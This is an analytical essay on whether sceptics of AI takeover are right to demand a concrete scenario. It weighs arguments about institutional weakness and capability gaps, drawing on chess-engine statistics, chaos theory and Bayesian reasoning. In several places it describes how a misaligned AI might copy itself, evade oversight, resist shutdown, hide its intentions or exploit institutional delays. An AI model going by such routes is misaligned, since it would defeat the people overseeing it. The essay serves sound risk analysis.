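# Demands for a concrete AI takeover scenario, and the reply that they overrate human institutions

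## The question "how, exactly?" and the two answers to it

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control over the course of events and humans can no longer take it back, whether or not anyone dies. Some philosophers and AI researchers have warned of this for years, and people who hear the warning often ask how, exactly, it would happen. Many of them see no reason to take the risk seriously until somebody gives them a concrete scenario, meaning a step-by-step account that names the means and the human responses. This is the scenario demand. People who think the risk is real can reply that the demand overrates human institutions, or that the details matter little once the AI is capable enough. These replies are easy to confuse, but they rest on different premises.

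The demand reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Coxon wrote that the coming systems would be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", but this list doesn't explain how those abilities would lead to everyone's death.

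The next day, Scribner (2026) used the question as a heading in *Here's how AI could kill us all*: "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" The article answered in broad terms that people might turn powerful AI into a weapon, or might lose control of it, in which case a rogue system could copy itself, evade oversight, resist shutdown and attack infrastructure. Scribner did not describe what governments or security teams would be doing meanwhile, so this falls well short of a concrete scenario. According to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, Coxon himself wrote that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and added: "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

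Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the same reporters that the arguments "don't really hold water". He called them "sci-fi", and useful to the labs for recruiting. That was more a dismissal than an argument, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a scenario in terms that someone could answer. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that even if machines wanted to take over, were superintelligent and could not simply be unplugged, one would still have to explain how motive plus superintelligence leads to the annihilation of the species. He had never seen anyone in the doom camp do this with any sophistication, and thought its members were constantly "selling humanity short".

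### Takeover and extinction are different claims

Marcus asked about extinction, which is a stronger claim than takeover and needs its own argument. An AI with irreversible control of governments and armies might keep people alive because it still needed them to run the power stations, or because its goals happened to include them. Someone arguing from takeover to extinction also has to show that the AI would have a reason to kill everyone, or would do so as a side effect of something else, and that it could reach the last survivors. Extinction doesn't require takeover either, since a nuclear war or an engineered disease could in principle kill everyone and leave no AI in charge.

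The September debate mixed the two. Scribner noted that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. The same article then listed probabilities of around 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction, so readers can't tell whether these people disagree. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) complained that people use "existential risks" to mean very different things, and gave Hubinger credit for at least writing "kill all humans". Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but considers AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure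 well worth debating.

Marcus's question looks different beside a dispute from the following month. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argued against the idea that rogue AI could overthrow governments by military force. The version Steckler quoted came from Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. In Cotra's scenario, an AI company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, and a rogue swarm of them gains control of the company and the development of later systems. By then, governments and armies may depend fully on those systems, and the swarm can seize hard power.

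Cotra's story describes a takeover in which nobody has to die. Even if every step were sound, it wouldn't answer Marcus's question about annihilation, and it could still come true if he is right that annihilation is far-fetched. When one person means takeover and the other means extinction, both can finish the argument believing they won.

Much of the press's answer to "how?" concerned people using AI against other people. ABC News summarised a 2025 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which outlined an attack with newly designed pathogens. In the report, humans oversaw and carried out the attack. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worried less about AI killing humanity than about some humans using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. These dangers may well be more urgent, but no AI gains control in them, so they are neither examples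 of takeover nor evidence against it.

### What both replies take for granted

Superintelligence here means AI that substantially exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Some writers define it more broadly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the extinction argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AI that surpasses humans in every capacity, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". That definition largely settles whether the AI could beat an army, since the AI is better than humans at war by definition. The narrower definition leaves open whether better thinking leads to greater force, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

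A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI progress does not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. They conclude that building one would be lethally dangerous. The demand for a concrete scenario challenges this conclusion. Both replies to the demand assume that the earlier claims hold and that an AI with the wrong goals would want control, presumably because control helps with almost any goal.

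Many critics reject those assumptions. Lambert doubts that AI improving itself will produce broadly superhuman systems, since human bottlenecks in building models will slow the process. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will try anytime soon. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to the whole framing and treats the world-ending machine as a story the AI industry tells about itself, which journalists repeated without asking where it came from. If any of them is right, a takeover may never get started, for reasons unrelated to the strength of human institutions.

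The question "how?" is about what happens if those doubts are mistaken, and Marcus sets his own doubts aside before asking it. From here on, we assume for the sake of argument that somebody builds a misaligned superintelligence and that it wants control. The remaining questions are whether it would get control, and whether anyone needs to know the method before believing that it could.

### The overrating reply

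Human institutions, in this dispute, are the organised bodies that would resist a takeover: governments, armed forces, companies, regulators, security teams. The overrating reply is that people who make the scenario demand assume these bodies are far harder to defeat than they are. Set out as premises (a reconstruction, and no one author's wording), it runs like this:

1. Someone who discounts the risk for want of a concrete scenario is presuming that human institutions would stop a takeover unless somebody shows otherwise.
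2. That presumption is sound only if human institutions reliably stop capable opponents, including opponents whose plans nobody described in advance.
3. Human institutions do not reliably do this.
4. Therefore the want of a concrete scenario is a poor reason to discount the risk.

The conclusion only removes one reason for feeling safe and doesn't establish how likely a takeover is. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, a factual claim about how institutions perform, and Marcus seems to believe roughly the opposite. He thinks the people who warn of doom underrate humanity and know nothing about how war works. People who make the overrating reply think he overrates human institutions, so at least one side must be wrong about the facts.

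Security professionals also disagree about it. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the AI break-ins so far "have generally been security incidents", and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less comfortable, and thought that a motivated and clever collective of 10,000 agents will at some point "figure out a way". Hall adds that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who eventually have to sleep. Both experts were talking about break-ins, which fall far short of a takeover, so their remarks are only loosely relevant to premise 3.

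Premise 1 is also easier to reject than it looks. People ask for scenarios for reasons unrelated to faith in institutions, such as wanting to know which defences to build. A person can also think governments are hopeless and still doubt that anything could kill eight billion people spread over every continent. Saying that people overrate institutions doesn't answer that doubt. The reply is much stronger against doubts about takeover than against doubts about extinction.

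### The gap reply

The other reply starts from the capability gap: the difference between what an AI, or many copies of it, can work out and carry out, and what its human opponents can. Again as a reconstruction:

1. When the capability gap between two opponents is large enough, the more capable one usually wins, and an observer can foresee this without foreseeing how.
2. The gap between a misaligned superintelligence and the human institutions opposing it would be large enough.
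3. Therefore an observer can expect the AI to win a contest for control without knowing what means it would use.
4. Therefore a concrete scenario adds little to the case for taking the risk seriously, and the lack of one takes little away.

The usual illustration is that a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who gives this reply is predicting a winner, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the demand for a scenario overrates human institutions.

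Coxon's remark about specific scenarios fits the gap reply and the sceptics' view equally well. You should expect to have trouble describing what a cleverer opponent would do, but you would also have trouble describing a route to extinction if there were none. The difficulty alone is therefore very little evidence for either view. An independent reason to believe premise 2 would help.

That premise is harder to establish than it sounds, because the gap can be wider for some abilities than for others. Lambert describes today's models as superhuman at mathematics and software engineering but badly limited in intuition and creativity. A superintelligence would by definition have lost most of that unevenness in its thinking. It could still be far ahead of humans in what it can work out and only slightly ahead in what it can carry out, if that takes factories, vehicles, materials or the cooperation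 of people who might refuse. Granting that the AI is superintelligent establishes only that it is far ahead in thinking, while the gap reply also depends on its being far ahead in carrying out its plans.

### How each reply can hold without the other

One way to compare the two answers is by how large a capability gap an AI would need to take over despite human institutions. People who make the overrating reply think the necessary gap is smaller than the sceptics suppose, while those who make the gap reply think a superintelligence would exceed it however large it was.

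Suppose the institutions are weak and the gap is modest. The AI is about as clever as a good human specialist, but it runs in thousands of copies around the clock. The agencies that might stop it notice late and then argue about whose job it is, and the AI takes over. The overrating reply was correct, although the gap was never overwhelming. Now suppose the institutions are excellent. They detect the intrusion quickly, share what they know and act together, but they lose anyway because the AI has found something nobody thought to guard. The sceptics rated the institutions accurately, and the gap reply was correct. If the institutions are strong and the gap is modest, neither reply works, and the sceptic is entitled to insist on hearing how the AI would win.

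Evidence against one reply can therefore leave the other unaffected. RAND's researchers, ABC News reported, concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards. This counts against the reply that people overrate human institutions, but only for nuclear command and control. Someone who believes in an overwhelming capability gap will still ask whether those safeguards would hold against a kind of attacker their designers never met.

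The same researchers also warned that their conclusion could change if AI models became part of the chain of decisions over nuclear weapons. Cotra's story depends on a similar change. In it, governments and armies do much to make the takeover possible by coming to rely on the systems that later turn on them. Once they do, the swarm might need a much smaller capability gap to defeat them.

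## Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

People who give the gap reply say they know how a contest between a superintelligence and human institutions would end, but can't describe the steps that would lead there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended this kind of forecast in two 2008 blog posts, using chess as his main example.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. If you asked him to predict either man's next move, he would name the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is about the final position on the board. An enormous number of possible final positions are wins for Kasparov, and Yudkowsky thinks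 the game is more likely to end in one of them than in a draw or a win for Mr. G, a prediction that would prove wrong if Kasparov lost.

His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. To be that confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city well enough. The last condition depends on the city as well as the driver, since even a brilliant driver can miss the flight in a strange city without a map. This condition is easy to overlook when the driver is a superintelligence and the city is the world's governments.

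Yudkowsky added in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) that when he plays someone stronger, the more a move surprises him, the surer he becomes that he will lose. A reader pointed out that against an opponent who moves at random, each baffling move makes you surer that you will win. So you can't work out who is stronger from the surprise alone, and have to know it already.

Yudkowsky later named this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor had rejected Vinge's idea for a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability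 of AI*, treats unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. Yudkowsky agrees that the moves are unpredictable but argues that we can still know something about the outcome.

A thought experiment about Deep Blue shows that predicting a player's moves is different from predicting whether it will win. On every turn, you write down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. Somebody then builds RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue plays a move to which you gave 2 percent, the move is probably better than you thought, because Deep Blue's search rated it above every alternative, including the ones you liked. If RandomBlue plays such a move, it did so by chance, and the move is probably as bad as you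 thought.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sort predictions into easy calls and hard calls. For example, it is easy to predict that a beginner will lose to a strong chess engine but hard to predict which moves will beat them. They think it is similarly easy to predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. They therefore present the book's extinction story as an illustration, not a forecast.

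The beginner's defeat is easy to predict because people have watched the same contest many times, chess leaves a lot of room for skill, and both players start with the same pieces. But a contest between an AI and human institutions could differ in all of these respects.

### What a chess rating rests on

Chess is useful here because its players have put numbers on the capability gap. The Elo system, which chess federations use, gives every player a rating based on results. Let *d* be the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. Counting a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point, the stronger player's expected score per game is

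expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 400 points this is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. For 800 points it is 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so they are 10 to 1 at a gap of 400 and 100 to 1 at 800. Someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can therefore make a very good forecast from the two players' ratings.

Upsets do happen. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes a win by Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, over Andrey Esipenko. "Super-GM" informally means a grandmaster who has passed 2700. If Esipenko's rating was 2700 and his opponent's was 1858, the gap was 842 points, and the formula predicts about one point for the weaker player per 128 games. The true gap in strength may well have been smaller, since young players often improve faster than their ratings.

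One point in 128 games hardly matters in a chess career, but an AI takeover is irreversible by definition, so institutions couldn't make up for one loss with later wins. An AI with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because people who caught one would presumably tighten their defences. Still, an AI might not need to be the favourite in any single attempt, a possibility the chess analogy tends to hide.

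The bigger difficulty is that the formula takes *d* as an input. Chess federations calculate *d* from many past games, played under fixed rules with equal starting material. No such record exists for contests between superintelligences and governments. Anyone who compares the contest to a beginner playing a grandmaster has chosen a large *d* by analogy, and the confident forecast follows from that choice.

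A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* compared Kasparov and the driver to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees although nobody can say in advance when it will switch the heating on. The reader argued that this is not mysterious, because control systems work by responding to whatever happens in order to reach a goal. But our forecast that Kasparov will defeat an ordinary master comes from his record of defeating them.

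Knowing how Deep Blue worked could not replace a record of its results. Yudkowsky argues in *Vingean uncertainty* that its programmers could justifiably believe, from the way it searched, that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. He is right, but Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996, by 4 points to 2, and won only the rematch. Its programmers had to play to find out whether it was strong enough to beat him.

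A record in one contest is some evidence about another. We can use Kasparov's results against other masters to predict how he would do against Mr. G, even if the two have never met, because all those games were chess. The record that Lambert credits to today's models is in mathematics and software engineering, which are different contests from a takeover. The AI break-ins of 2026 are more like a takeover but still fall far short of one.

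People who find the gap reply convincing often have in mind humans' record against other animals. But Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), think our lead over chimpanzees owes more to passing on knowledge than to individual intelligence. Humans did not grow much cleverer between the hunter-gatherers and the scientific revolution, yet what they could do together increased enormously. On this view, a very clever AI would face the accumulated knowledge and organisation of a whole civilisation, a far stronger opponent than any individual. This seems right, but many copies of an AI could also pool what they learn, and they would start with most of what humans have written down.

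### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

An AI attempting a takeover might start with no army, factories or supply chain of its own, and would have to make up for this with skill. Chess offers a way to measure how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. In a game at material odds, the stronger side removes some of its own pieces before the first move. A group of enthusiasts runs the Leela odds bots, versions of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero that specialise in starting from such positions.

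In 2024, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero surprised many players with its results at knight odds, where it starts without one of its knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that it won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 of its 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, at 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move. In December it played a stronger grandmaster, Awonder Liang, and won 6, drew 7 and lost 1, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All 6 wins came in the 10 games at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. In the other four games, Liang won once and drew three times.

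Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports the scores of three handicap matches that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played against a chess engine in 2025. Nakamura drew a match of very short "bullet" games in which the engine had no queen. In blitz, where each player has a few minutes, he lost 14–2 when the engine had no knight and 9.5–4.5 when it had no rook. The Elo formula can convert these scores into rating differences: a player who takes a share *s* of the points is performing 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)) rating points above the opponent. The engine therefore performed about 340 points better than Nakamura without a knight and 130 points better without a rook. The matches were short and the engine's hardware had been upgraded, so the gap between those figures is only a rough estimate of how much more the missing rook weakened the engine than the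 missing knight did. Nakamura had expected the missing rook to make more of a difference.

Those games were fast, which favors the engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a test on 29 November 2025 that gave the humans more time. Club players and masters with an average rating of 2166 each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played at blitz speed. Starting without a rook, the engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 71 percent of the points and a performance rating of 2321. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97 percent on an automatic measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 92 percent.

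A rating of 2321 is that of a good master, but it is far below the engine's blitz performance with the same handicap. Playing without a rook against opponents from the world's top 50, mostly at 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move, the engine had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of 2909. The Jerusalem write-up puts the difference at about 600 points, somewhat more than the usual gap in quality between fast and slow human chess.

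In early 2026 the operators of the chess engine Leela offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could come out ahead over 30 blitz games against it when it gave up its queen for one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that one grandmaster and quite a few international masters tried on the first day and scored so badly that the operators allowed an extra second per move. After more than 400 games at the slower speed, only Jeffery Xiong had a winning score, 20–14. Xiong is rated over 2700 in blitz, and even he lost more games than he won on his first day.

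The engine's skill made up for a large material handicap, but only up to a point. For slow games, the operators estimate that a player rated about 2600 would score evenly against the engine at knight odds, a player rated 2400 at rook odds, and an experienced adult rated about 2000 at two-knight odds. These estimates come from few games, but they suggest that ordinary club players can beat an engine no human can match on equal terms if the handicap is large enough and they have time to think.

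We can't convert a handicap in knights into one in factories or police forces, so the numbers don't carry over to a takeover, but the engine's method may be more informative. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the engine's odd style with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks at random can't be exploited but can't exploit anyone either. An engine that is a rook down needs its opponent to make mistakes, so it plays moves that a perfect opponent would punish but a human usually won't. In Jerusalem it kept positions so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. An AI with few resources could do well in the same way if it knew where its opponents tend to fail, which is different from being good at physics or mathematics.

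The bots also had practice, since their programmers trained neural networks specifically for odds play. Switching to a specialised network made them much stronger at knight odds. Xiong thought his earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. In a takeover attempt, both sides may get few rehearsals, and if humans lose the first real contest, they don't get to learn from it.

The rules of the 2026 challenges protected the engine in ways the real world would not protect a misaligned AI. The human players could not use chess engines, and in the challenge that followed, the organisers did not count wins that came from the bot crashing or losing its connection. Against a misaligned AI, people would use every computer they had, and shutting it down would count as a win. But the rules also restrained the engine, which had to wait its turn and could not run extra copies of itself on the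 same board or pay its opponent to lose.

### Games too simple for skill, and systems too chaotic

All of this assumes that the contest leaves room for the smarter side to play better. Most people learn as children how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe, for example, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the game. A superintelligence would do no better. Yudkowsky accepts in *Vingean uncertainty* that in a simple and closed enough domain, we may already know the best play, in which case nobody can surprise us by improving on it.

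Skill can also stop helping because nobody, however clever, can predict the outcome. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball as its example. The ball's path is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 240 million, which takes an error the size of an atom to roughly the size of a disk.

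Locating the ball a thousand times more precisely would let someone predict only log(1000) / log(5), or about four, more bounces. More intelligence doesn't help when the missing information is physically unavailable. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* extends this to any chaotic system, because quantum effects guarantee some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it to the scale of everyday objects surprisingly quickly.

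This rules out one kind of takeover story, in which an AI wins by saying a carefully chosen sentence to one person and setting off a chain of events that no human could follow. It also counts against the idea that an AI could persuade anyone of anything by simulating their brain and testing sentences on the copy. AI Impacts argues that chaos among neurons typically takes hold in less than a second, so even an excellent copy would soon diverge from the person in any behaviour that depends on that chaos. But an AI could still learn what tends to work on people, which is all that fraudsters need to know.

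The main reply is that winning doesn't require much prediction. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong answered that a capable planner would make plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another, responding to *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, observed that control usually means avoiding situations where you would have to perform like a genius. Good pinball players, for example, steer the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but argues that it could still outsmart humanity.

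The writer Gwern goes further in a passage posted at Understanding AI, arguing that the instability that makes a system hard to predict also makes it "powerful to control", because a small push at the right moment has a large effect. But whoever is pushing has to see the moment coming and have the means to push. AI Impacts gives the example of weather, over which people have some influence without long-range forecasts because they can seed clouds, though they would have to adjust every day as the uncertainty grew.

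I expect a fight for control would involve some procedures simple enough for humans to have perfected, computer networks where skill matters a lot, and markets or crowds that nobody can forecast for long. The gap reply holds only if the outcome would depend mainly on the parts where skill matters, and chaos theory can't settle whether it would.

### Planning far ahead in a noisy world

Barak and Edelman built a fuller argument on the same idea. They grant that AI will far outperform people at many kinds of work, including software engineering and hacking, but they divide tasks by time horizon. Designing a bridge is short-term work because others can judge the design on its own merits, whereas leading a company or a country takes a strategy that nobody can assess until it has played out. As the horizon grows, the world becomes harder to predict, and at some point a sophisticated model does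 no better than a rule of thumb. Extra intelligence therefore helps less with longer-term goals, and a takeover is about as long-term as a goal can be.

Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 and mayors about 0.6. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

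AI Impacts suggests that companies may be trading some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma, which would produce the pattern in the Swedish figures even if intelligence helped executives a great deal. The data also cover only the range of human intelligence, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it. AI Impacts concludes that the argument makes the AI's advantage smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

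A strategist can also do well without a long plan. Readers discussing *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that most chess engines keep no strategy from one move to the next, but search some way ahead from each new position and choose a move. An AI could pursue control in this way, gathering money, access and allies when chances arose and changing course when something failed. Each step would be the kind of mid-range problem at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. But adapting works only if the AI can survive its mistakes, and an AI that people catch early may not get another chance.

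Barak and Edelman also make an argument that adaptation doesn't answer. They say the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who have powerful short-term AI of their own, which they could use to write software with mathematical proofs of security or to monitor other AI systems. The human side would be much stronger than humanity is today. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence, but its reason is the general one that humans are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

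Some of the essay's assumptions about AI now look wrong. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful sequences of actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. They gave a reason to expect this to continue. If each step carries some chance *p* of a dead end, the chance of getting through *H* steps to a reward is (1 − p)^H. If *p* is 1 percent, that chance is about 37 percent for 100 steps and 0.004 percent for 1,000.

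Developers have since made reinforcement learning a central part of training language models, first for long chains of reasoning in mathematics and programming and then for agents that use computers over many steps. The expectation that powerful systems would mostly train on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, therefore no longer matches how developers build them. The formula still holds, but these models start out competent enough that dead ends are rarer. If the chance of a dead end is 0.1 percent per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is back up to 37 percent. These advances don't show that an AI can carry out a strategy lasting years against opponents in a world it can't predict. Barak and Edelman accepted for the sake of argument that such an AI might exist, and their claim that its advantage would be modest remains largely untested.

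Barak and Edelman's picture of humans defended by short-term AI has also become less secure. It depends on the defenders' tools having no long-term goals of their own. If the same agents do both short tasks and long projects, institutions can't easily buy only the short-term kind. In Cotra's scenario, the extra strength they credit to humans would belong to the AIs instead.

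## The argument that the question overrates human institutions

The overrating reply is an objection to one inference, not a forecast of who would win. Someone has heard warnings about AI takeover for years and has asked how it would happen, but has never heard a convincing answer, so they conclude that there is probably no way to do it.

The lack of a convincing takeover scenario is reassuring if someone would probably have found a workable route by now. If human institutions were close to unbeatable, they would have only a few weak points and specialists would know most of them, so anyone who asked the specialists and heard nothing convincing could reasonably stop worrying. But if institutions have many weak points, which an attacker could combine in many ways, a takeover could succeed by a route nobody had thought to describe.

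An obvious objection is that if institutions are so weak, it should be easy to describe how to beat them. It may well be. People have written plenty of takeover scenarios, but the asker hasn't found one convincing. Someone who thinks governments and security teams nearly always win will find every scenario unconvincing, including any that would work. The lack of a convincing scenario therefore results partly from the belief it seems to support.

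This version of the argument is a reconstruction, but Nate Soares has come close to making it. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Jon Bateman asked him why police and intelligence services couldn't deal with an escaped AI as they deal with cartels and terrorist groups. Soares gave the gap reply, that a clever enough AI might have moves that win very quickly. He also answered that the real world tends not to respond to dangers very competently. About ten years earlier, he said, people used to assure him that nobody would ever let an AI onto the internet, and that it would speak only to trained gatekeepers who filtered its output. Developers then connected their AIs to the internet as soon as they could.

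The story is good evidence that people overestimate how cautious AI developers will be. It is weaker evidence about how institutions would treat an enemy, because the developers presumably had customers waiting and thought their systems were safe enough. Soares also conceded that people might recover from some early losses of control.

### How much a missing scenario should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the two sides differ. Let F mean that takeover is feasible, in the sense that a misaligned superintelligence that wanted control could get it. Let M mean that a convincing scenario is missing. Then

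P(F | M) = P(M | F) × P(F) / [P(M | F) × P(F) + P(M | not F) × P(not F)]

Suppose you initially think there is a 30 percent chance that takeover is feasible. Suppose also that a convincing scenario will be missing 80 percent of the time if takeover is feasible and 98 percent of the time if it isn't, with the other 2 percent allowing for persuasive stories about something impossible. Bayes' rule then gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.686), or about 26 percent, so the missing scenario lowers your estimate by only four points.

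Now suppose you think that a feasible takeover would leave the scenario missing just 10 percent of the time. The formula gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.686), or about 4 percent, and you have good reason to relax. The only number that has changed is P(M | F):

| If takeover is feasible, a convincing scenario is missing | Chance that takeover is feasible, given that one is missing |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 4% |
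| 40% of the time | 15% |
| 60% of the time | 21% |
| 80% of the time | 26% |
| 95% of the time | 29% |

The 98 percent matters far less here. Lowering it to 90, to allow for people falling for good stories more often, raises the 26 percent to 28 and the 4 percent to 5.

The dispute is over how often the asker would lack a convincing scenario even if a takeover were feasible. The asker gets one only if somebody thinks of a workable route and describes it in public, and the asker believes it. If each of these three steps happened 60 percent of the time, given the ones before it, the asker would lack a convincing scenario about 78 percent of the time. To lower that to 10 percent, each step would have to happen about 97 percent of the time.

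These figures are made up, but they show that someone can discount the lack of a scenario without thinking any one step unlikely. A person who thinks of a route may also keep quiet for fear of helping an attacker. To treat the lack of a scenario as strong evidence, the asker has to believe that experts would find the route, that they would publish it, and that the asker would recognise it as sound.

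### "Humans would simply stop it"

Confidence in institutions most affects the asker's own judgement. When someone proposes a step in a takeover, the asker answers that humans would simply prevent it, and gives the same answer when offered a different step.

*Takeover Not Required* (2025), a single-author essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists five of these answers. The first is that people will keep AI out of crucial systems. If they do let it in, they will stay in control of it. If it starts to act in ways they don't understand, they will remove it. If they can't remove it, they will take more drastic action, such as shutting down large parts of the power grid. And they will do all this before it is too late.

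The essay accepts that all these options are physically possible but calls them "fabricated" because they leave out the inconvenient parts. Hackers might choose not to attack a large bank, but no sensible security consultant would tell the bank to rely on that.

All five answers assume that people would notice the danger, agree about it and act in time. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave a well-known version in 2016. As Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, report, he asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI driving them to extinction and then go about turning the computers off. His question mentions noticing and acting, but skips the part where people have to agree. (By 2023 Schmidt had come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.)

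People might not notice the threat in time. Soares argues in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), another podcast interview, that a superintelligence wouldn't let humanity know there was a problem until it was too late to solve. This relies on the AI being very good at hiding. MIRI's author argues instead that no clear line separates a safe system from a dangerous one, so some reasonable-sounding expert will always be willing to argue that one more step is fine. People could then miss the threat even if they saw everything the AI was doing.

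Agreement is even harder to reach when the remedy itself does harm. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute, but critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay uses this example to suggest that a proposal to switch off the internet for three days would have little chance. But a tribute is a poor guide to what governments will do in an emergency, and in 2020 many closed schools, shops and borders at enormous cost. The essay's better point is that governments take such measures only when enough people believe there is an emergency, and a threat from AI could remain in dispute until very late.

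People would also need a way to shut an AI down in time. Soares told Clearer Thinking that governments could install off switches in every data centre and monitor the centres for danger. He thinks this would make the world safer, but nobody has done it. He adds that a clever AI would expect people to use the switch and would copy itself elsewhere first. The lack of switches is an institutional weakness that governments could fix, whereas the copying depends on the AI's abilities. Someone who says "just unplug it" may be overrating institutions or underrating the AI, and it helps to know which.

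Delay also makes it harder to act. The MIRI essay describes a hypothetical hospital that adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a standard that everyone accepted until recently, but it would now look like killing 100 patients a week.

The same essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly, trades far more often and makes much more money. If the AIs are reliably better than human traders, the careful firm loses business to the reckless one. But airlines and drug companies accept slow and costly checks because regulators impose the same checks on their competitors. The example shows that one careful firm isn't enough, but it leaves open whether a regulator could make every firm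 take the same care.

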